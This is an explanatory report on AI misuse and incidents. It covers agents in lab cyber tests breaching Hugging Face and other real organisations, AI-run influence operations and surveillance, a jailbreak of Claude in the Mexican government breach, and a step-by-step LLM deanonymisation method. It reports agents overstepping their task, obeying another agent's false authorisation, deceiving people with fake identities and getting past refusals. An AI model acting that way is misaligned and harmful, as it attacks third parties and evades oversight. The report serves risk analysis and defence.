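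Agents also adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials or other access for the group. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated, noting in its written reasoning that the task did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

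Not every agent joined in. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't", and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But the other agents could still continue, and the discoveries on the board remained available to any agent that arrived later.

### OpenAI's remedies and its critics

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company has made several lasting changes:

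- Agents doing risky work run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw should not be enough to let them out.
- Automated monitors read the reasoning and actions of capable models during tests and training that involve tools. If a serious alert reaches staff and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.
- Training now rewards models for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping.
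- Models also practise rejecting instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this does not show how well they would catch something unfamiliar. An alert is also useful only if staff respond properly, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

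In another experiment, OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. Attempts to compromise computer systems outside the task became more than 100 times rarer. Even this may not be enough for a company that runs many tests. If one run in ten included such an attempt without these measures, a 100-fold reduction would still leave about ten such runs in every 10,000.

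Critics first complained about how little OpenAI disclosed. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points by the time Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack in late July.

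In its August report, OpenAI addressed many of these complaints by acknowledging the missed warnings and giving a detailed timeline. But Forlini noticed that it left out the prompt given to the agents. The omission is serious because OpenAI's own experiment suggests that instructions can greatly change how often agents go out of bounds. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents ignored clear limits or never received any.

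The incident also raised doubts about OpenAI's assessment of how dangerous its models were. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts took the attack as a sign that the models had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's own risk framework. In August, OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra models might have reached that level.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

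On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in a test by the UK's AISI also began attacking outsiders. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated company networks, in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had. It had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like a human attacker's, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox.

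UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, spread over 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That percentage is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

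In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attacks had narrowly failed because of a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

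Mistakes in the test explain part of this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But in some other runs, Mythos 5 went beyond those limits even though it had the correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking real systems, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

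Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this excuse by recreating the situation in simulations. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated, and that it frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that such failures also matter outside tests because people increasingly give agents long tasks without supervising them.

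### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The prompts in the tests, which were built by an outside company called Irregular, told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

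| Model | Target | Result | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Any system that installed a malicious package it had published in a public software library | 15 real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
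| Internal research model (one run) | One company's application, found after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | Broke in using well-known techniques | Eventually stopped |

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had also broken into real systems during a test in January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that reported attacks on real systems by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

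Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had received false information about its surroundings. It was also encouraged that its newest model, an internal one, had stopped by itself. Anthropic revised both judgments after a more thorough investigation. It admitted that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from Claude's written reasoning alone. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of the researchers' repetitions.

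In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

OpenAI's agents had to find new flaws to leave their sandbox and enter Hugging Face. Claude used an open connection and mostly exploited weak passwords and unprotected systems. Even these simple methods escaped detection by the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July.

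### What a hostile operator could direct

The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose the target and divided the work among themselves without any person's approval, whereas people chose the targets and approved each important step in the espionage carried out with Claude in 2025. Someone with comparable models could presumably direct them at a chosen target without first having to get them out of a sandbox. OpenAI considers attacks by such groups of agents a credible near-term threat to companies, and expects future attacks to be more sophisticated than this one. Hugging Face concluded that the technology makes a broad, patient attack cheaper to run.

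The safeguards were disabled during these incidents, which is a good reason not to expect similar ones when ordinary customers use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it investigated in depth. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured is much less relevant to misuse, because it shows how rarely agents go out of bounds when their instructions discourage it, and a hostile operator would write instructions that encourage it.

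A provider's safeguards also don't restrain someone who runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is not necessarily as capable as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, but an attacker no longer needs a closed developer's permission to use a model about as capable as the one that attacked the software project in AISI's test.

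The unusual test setting also limits what can be inferred from the break-in. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and the message board let separate runs pool their computing. A criminal group would have to pay for that computing or steal it. Anthropic points out that cyber tests also favour persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and companies run these tests many thousands of times. The six break-ins that Anthropic initially reported were about one in every 23,500 runs it reviewed, so they give little reason to expect such attacks in everyday office work.

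The rate of unprompted attacks matters little for misuse, because a hostile operator would ask for an attack every time. The important figure is how often a directed attack succeeds against a defended target, and these incidents don't establish that rate. The Hugging Face break-in was one striking success against one company. Anthropic's internal model scanned thousands of systems before finding one it could enter, which is better evidence for opportunistic attacks than for targeted ones. AISI's case shows that agents can attempt elaborate deception, but the deception failed.

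A hostile operator might also find such agents hard to control. At Hugging Face, the agents got in one another's way, and one complained on the message board that others had ignored requests to pause. That would be a serious drawback for a spy trying to stay hidden, but less of one for a gang trying to steal as much data as possible before anyone reacted.

Attacks can also start in AI laboratories without any hostile operator. Tests like these combine unreleased models, weakened safeguards and large amounts of computing power. OpenAI was able to stop its agents, so this was loss of control only in the broad sense, but it did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had no easy way to recognise the source either. In its announcement of 16 July, it considered two explanations, a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight one,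 but the agents had come from a developer's own safety test.

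## Covert influence operations that use AI

A covert influence operation tries to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. To succeed, it needs people to see its material and take it seriously. AI could help by making content cheaper to produce, by letting a small team run many false personas (invented people with their own accounts and histories), or by making each message more persuasive. There is strong evidence that it makes content cheaper and growing evidence that it helps with personas. The evidence on persuasion comes mostly from experiments.

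### A Chinese operator and the Japanese prime minister

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The user wanted to spread hostile comments about Takaichi, send politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and use fake social media accounts to stir up anger about the cost of living. The plan also called for accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings, directing anger at American tariffs, and posting favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

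ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's advice. According to other reports from this user, teams in the same province had experimented with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, but if it is true, the refusal probably did little to hinder the campaign.

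OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the status report, which translates as "right-wing symbiont". They found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside cartoons attacking Takaichi. Hardly anyone had seen them. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, its most popular image on Pixiv had 108, and its posts on X typically got no reaction. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so the surviving posts may understate its reach.

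The campaign belonged to a much larger programme that the user called "cyber special operations". The user claimed that the programme employed 300 people in one province and ran thousands of accounts. According to one of the operators' own updates, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

View counts are a poor measure of the harm done by some of the programme's work, because the intended audience may be one person. The user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, filing thousands of complaints to get another critic's account restricted, and posing as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States. According to the user, some targets posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not verify every claim, but it found online traces of several, including the obituary.

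### Seventy fake news sites and a radio station

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude and rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads rather than whether anyone believes it. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

One of the largest of these operations was GTG-54002, which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operation ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic believes the articles' politics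 depended on who was paying. Most of the articles it identified drew little visible reaction, and it placed the operation in Category Two. Anthropic stopped the operation early, so nobody knows what audience the sites might have built.

GTG-04001 was a single Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The operator used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded in 2017. Claude turned pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts that seemed to come from local journalists. It also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces, but Claude refused. Telegram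 channels and local news outlets repeated the station's content. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, higher than any other case it rated.

The French network published far more widely, but the operator in Bangui had a station that people already listened to.

### Cheaper content and more personas

Producing false news now takes very little labour. One operator in rural Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 300 false stories. The operator aimed them at villagers with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

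Operators sometimes use AI to promote their main content rather than to create it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced a ban on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the institute's website relied on copied and misattributed academic work, and the operators used ChatGPT to write the posts that sent people there.

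False personas used to require more staff, because each one needs a believable history and must not be traceable to the others. An operation aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, automated much of this work for about a thousand X accounts. Its software made each account behave normally for a while before using it, and regularly changed the account's internet address. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician's posts received. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread to real communities.

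Agents can also impersonate people in conversation. A network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had an agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. The agent copied the activist's style and held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The network's agents used shared files that listed words to avoid, sources to use and ways to escape detection, so they could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

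### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, covered 707 political issues and 19 models. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations about candidates in real elections. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour as well as opinion.

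| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 British adults | People who had no persuasive conversation | Average shift of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than 2,300 Americans, with further trials in Canada and Poland | Random assignment to an AI backing one of the two leading candidates | Larger than the usual effect of video adverts |
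| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779 British adults | People who discussed a neutral topic with an AI | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed a real petition, in two studies |

In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42% of the opinion shift produced by GPT-4o remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the effect Lin's team measured remained when they contacted participants again some weeks later.

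AI seems to be more persuasive in conversation than in static messages. A British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over generic ones, but the British study was much larger. The two studies' results were more similar for tailoring messages to the individual, which many people had feared most. Tailoring added less than half a point to the persuasive effect in the British study.

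The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, but this made them less accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, the false claims do not seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore do just as well with many true but one-sided facts.

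An operator does not need a leading model either. The researchers had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, about the same as GPT-4o's in August 2024. The second model was based on GPT-4o, so the result does not show that a group could do all of this on its own computers.

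### From a paid conversation to a vote

A shift of 9.4 points on a scale of agreement does not mean that 9.4% of people changed their vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 still disagrees. Opinions can also change without affecting behaviour. In the petition experiments, the approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. The conversations mainly got signatures from people who already sympathised with the cause. That could still matter in an election, where much of a campaign's work is getting supporters to turn out, but signing a petition online takes much less effort than voting.

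The participants were also paid to take part. In Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change users' political views. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began arguing against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

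Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The researchers estimated that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

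The hidden campaign failed largely because basic income seldom came up. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of the treated group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page, but the share reached only 60%.

Suppose, generously, that a campaign could produce the 21-point shift in everyone it talked to, that it reached 2% of voters, and that a third of the effect lasted until polling day. The overall vote would move by 0.14 points (21 × 0.02 × ⅓). That would decide only a very close election, and only if the other side did nothing similar.

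Velez and colleagues tested a different threat from false personas. Their experiment resembles a company secretly steering customers who came to its chatbot for other reasons. A false persona, by contrast, can join a group that already talks about politics and raise any subject.

### Getting and keeping an audience

Many researchers think an influence operation's main problem is getting attention, which AI does not supply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues called attention a critical bottleneck, since few people will choose to have long political arguments with a machine. OpenAI's February report contains a small natural experiment of this. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found that different X accounts had posted six of them. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers,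 while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Six tweets are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the contrast between the fake news sites and the radio station.

Coordinated agents could build an audience as well as write for one. They could spend months in online communities, behaving like ordinary members, noticing which messages get a response and sharing what they learn. They could also make a fringe opinion look popular by agreeing with one another. The agents in OpenAI's tests set up a shared message board without being told to, which shows that agents can coordinate. The network that impersonated the Iranian activist shows how an agent can exploit the trust a real person has earned.

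There is still no public evidence that agents have built a large, genuine political following this way. The Malaysian platform automated a thousand accounts but apparently reached almost nobody. Agents seem more likely to succeed first in private chats and small groups, where people trust those they know. Success there would also be harder for outsiders to detect, because private conversations have no public view counts.

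Operators can reach people more easily through news outlets that already have an audience than by building their own. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October. The operation used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. In an earlier Russian operation, African news sites ran articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who does not appear to exist. That operation's Facebook pages, by contrast, attracted little interest.

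### The 2026 American midterms

Bengio and colleagues found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread. More cases have since come to light. Besides the Russian and Iranian operations, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts linked to China that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity costs. Because companies select which cases to publish, these cases cannot show how common such operations are.

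Three weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia had been the most aggressive of the three countries online. It was not clear whether any of them was yet using AI to plan campaigns against the midterms.

The clearest case came on 20 October, when a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI search summaries, along with Microsoft's Copilot, repeated the accusation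 to people who asked about it. No reliable reports yet contradicted the story, so the chatbots had few other sources.

It is hard to say how much such answers matter. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. That figure may miss people who only saw an AI summary above their search results. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about 40% of voters had received election details from such a summary.

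Domestic campaigns used AI much more openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. These figures show how quickly AI content has spread through politics, but not how much of it was covert or whether it changed any votes. No published evidence shows that a covert AI operation changed the result of a race.

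### Safeguards for content, personas and persuasion

The main proposals deal mostly with false personas. None does much about cheap content, because operators can produce it with open-weight models.

| Safeguard | Cheaper content | Many false personas | More persuasive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts | Slows operators who depend on one provider | Destroys the followers and history an account has built up | No direct effect |
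| Sharing intelligence | Makes it harder to move between providers | Helps investigators connect accounts that look separate | No direct effect |
| Labelling | No effect | May expose artificial profile photos | May make people more sceptical |
| Proof of personhood | No effect | Limits how many accounts one person can run | Makes it harder to fake a majority |

Removal by a social media platform usually damages an influence operation more than a ban by an AI provider. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models for different parts of their work. A social media account with thousands of followers is harder to replace, though software that automatically prepares new accounts reduces the loss. The speed of removal also matters. The Talarico video, for example, reached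 most of the audience it needed within a day.

Sharing intelligence has helped to uncover influence operations. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who was generating tweets in batches of 50 and passing them off as the views of ordinary citizens. All Eyes on Wagner helped to expose the operation in Bangui. Governments can contribute information that companies lack, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

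Labels can be visible notices or hidden marks that software can read. They work best when publishers are willing to use them, and covert operators are not. Several operators told models to avoid dashes and other habits associated with AI writing, and some removed identifying data from their files. Detection is also unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbot itself had made them.

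A label that says only "made with AI" might not reduce persuasion much, since participants in Lin's experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds. Saying whose interests a message serves may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased. For a covert operation, investigators would first have to find out who is behind it.

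Proof of personhood would require account holders to show that they are real people who have not already registered, ideally without revealing their names. A trusted body could check each person once and issue a digital credential, which a platform would accept for one account. If every platform did this, the 300 staff in the Chinese operator's province could run only 300 accounts on each platform, instead of thousands in total. They could still buy or borrow other people's credentials, and a government that issues credentials could issue false ones.

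Proof of personhood would also carry risks for the people these operations target. A dissident who posts anonymously would have to trust that nobody could link the credential to a name, and people without accepted documents might lose their accounts. The system would not have stopped Radio Lengo Songo, because a radio station does not need false accounts to reach its listeners.

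## Surveillance and mass theft of personal data

Governments and companies hold records on millions of people, and much more information about them is public. Most of this information does little harm to any one person until someone reads it and works out which pieces belong together, which used to take teams of analysts. Language models can now do much of that work for states that watch their critics and criminals who steal whole databases.

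### Who used Claude to watch people

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. Most of the operations involved people linked to the governments of China, Iran or Mali.

| Probable operator | Targets | Claude's part | Progress before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Wrote software for an interception platform, Lakana 360 | Platform in use |
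| Two units tied to Iranian security agencies | Iranians at home and opponents abroad | Built tools that harvest identities, and analysed 155,216 tweets | At least one tool in use |
| Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Translated sources and wrote dossiers | Regular reports |
| Chinese municipal police and state security | Petitioners, activists and exiles | Wrote briefings and named people to "control" | Daily reports |
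| Contractor for Chinese state security | Uyghurs in Syria and Uyghur journalists abroad | Profiled people and drafted messages to recruit informants | Conversations with targets |
| S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorted people by location, social group and politics | Pilot |

Anthropic had high confidence in the Iranian link, but low confidence that the people recruiting informants in Syria were contractors rather than state employees.

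The Lakana 360 surveillance platform covers all three of Mali's mobile networks. It can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. Claude helped a consultant build the software but did not read the intercepted messages. A model on the intelligence service's own computers writes the dossiers, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with development but left the platform running.

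In China, a police academy student asked Claude for a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In the same group of cases, a state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic did not report that anyone used this information to attack or intimidate the marchers.

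### How existing records become usable

In one operation against Uyghurs in Syria, the operator used other software to copy conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned the conversations into Chinese-language records, matched people's identities across platforms, and picked out those who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money or separated from their families. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because the Chinese authorities could threaten those relatives. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they arrived, so the operator did not need to know Arabic.

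Reading is often the largest part of surveillance work. One of the Iranian units had Claude analyse its collection of 155,216 tweets and ended up with 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At ten seconds per tweet, a person would have needed about 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks. An intelligence service that relies on human readers has to decide in advance whose posts are worth reading, but with AI it can start with everyone's posts and use the software to suggest suspects.

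Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Governments may still be targeting the same groups, such as Uyghurs and Iranian dissidents, but lower costs let them monitor more people in each group. The Chinese religious affairs desk kept files on private citizens as well as cardinals. Anthropic said that a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work once done by many teams, but it gave no staff numbers for comparison.

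It also did not give the accuracy of the results. The S2T platform asked Claude for a confidence rating with each guess about a person's politics, but a model can give a high rating to a wrong guess. Someone mislabeled as an opponent may be questioned or watched without ever learning why.

### The Mexican government breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations, according to the Israeli company Gambit Security. The organisations included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and Mexico City's civil registry. SOCRadar, another security company, attributes the campaign to one operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

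The intruder told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a program that pays people to report security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, because an honest tester has no reason to hide their activity, but the intruder got past its refusals in about 40 minutes. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity.

GPT-4.1 mainly helped the intruder understand the data from the break-in. A custom program sent the model data from 305 internal servers, and the model produced 2,597 reports, which the intruder gave to Claude to guide the next steps. OpenAI said that its models had refused the intruder's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account, unless OpenAI was counting only openly malicious requests and the reports looked like ordinary office work.

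The most quoted figure is 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, and Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* explains that the records cover organisations as well as individuals, so the figure is not a count of people. Gambit put the whole theft at 150 gigabytes, which is less than 800 bytes per taxpayer record even if the theft included nothing else. Unless the data was compressed, that is enough for a name, an address and some numbers but hardly a full tax file. Gambit also counted 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million records of property owners.

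The Mexican authorities dispute much of this. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) reports that the tax authority said it found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. However, Gambit had found the intruder's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material, and both AI companies banned accounts after looking into its findings. Someone almost certainly used the models against Mexican government systems, but the exact number of stolen records is less certain because it rests mainly on Gambit's analysis.

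It is also unclear why the intruder wanted the data. Thomson Reuters reports that the intruder used Claude to try to obtain the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signatures, which could let a thief sign documents in someone else's name. Victims can easily replace a stolen password, but they cannot change their date of birth and would find it difficult to change their national identity number.

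### GTG-50029's search tool for exposing people

GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking activist who used stolen API keys to run attacks, wanted to expose political opponents. In spring 2026 the activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist's AI agents took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The activist also stole lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors.

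The activist then used Claude to build a search engine called "fafsearch". It combined the newly stolen files with tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The software standardized telephone and identity numbers to match records about the same person. The activist published the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

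Much of the harm came from combining datasets. A leaked health identifier doesn't reveal a person's politics, and a membership list may lack a current address, but a hostile stranger with both can learn what someone believes and where to find them. Criminals had built searchable collections of stolen data before, but Anthropic considered this one of the clearest cases it had seen of AI-assisted programming being used to violate privacy on a large scale, because one person had built the whole platform.

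### Finding the person behind an account

People who post under a false name have usually relied on nobody having the time to work out who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove that protection. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. They knew which accounts matched because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to find each person's account in a pool of about 89,000.

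The attack had four steps:

1. A model summarised each account's posts into a profile of the writer's work, interests and background.
2. Software turned the profiles into lists of numbers, so that similar profiles had similar numbers, and picked the 100 closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. One model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the attack offered an answer only if the score was high enough.

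The attack is measured by recall, the share of people whose account it correctly finds, and precision, the share of its proposed matches that are correct. Requiring more confidence before proposing a match raises precision but lowers recall, because the attack proposes fewer matches. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of people.

| Precision | Recall | Correct matches | Wrong matches | No answer |
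|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.2% | 535 | 59 | 393 |
| 99% | 45.1% | 445 | 4 | 538 |

A random guess would have been right once in 89,000 attempts, and an older matching method found only 0.1% of the people at either level of precision. The result at 99% precision is somewhat unstable, because a separate test on a pool of the same size gave a recall of 33%.

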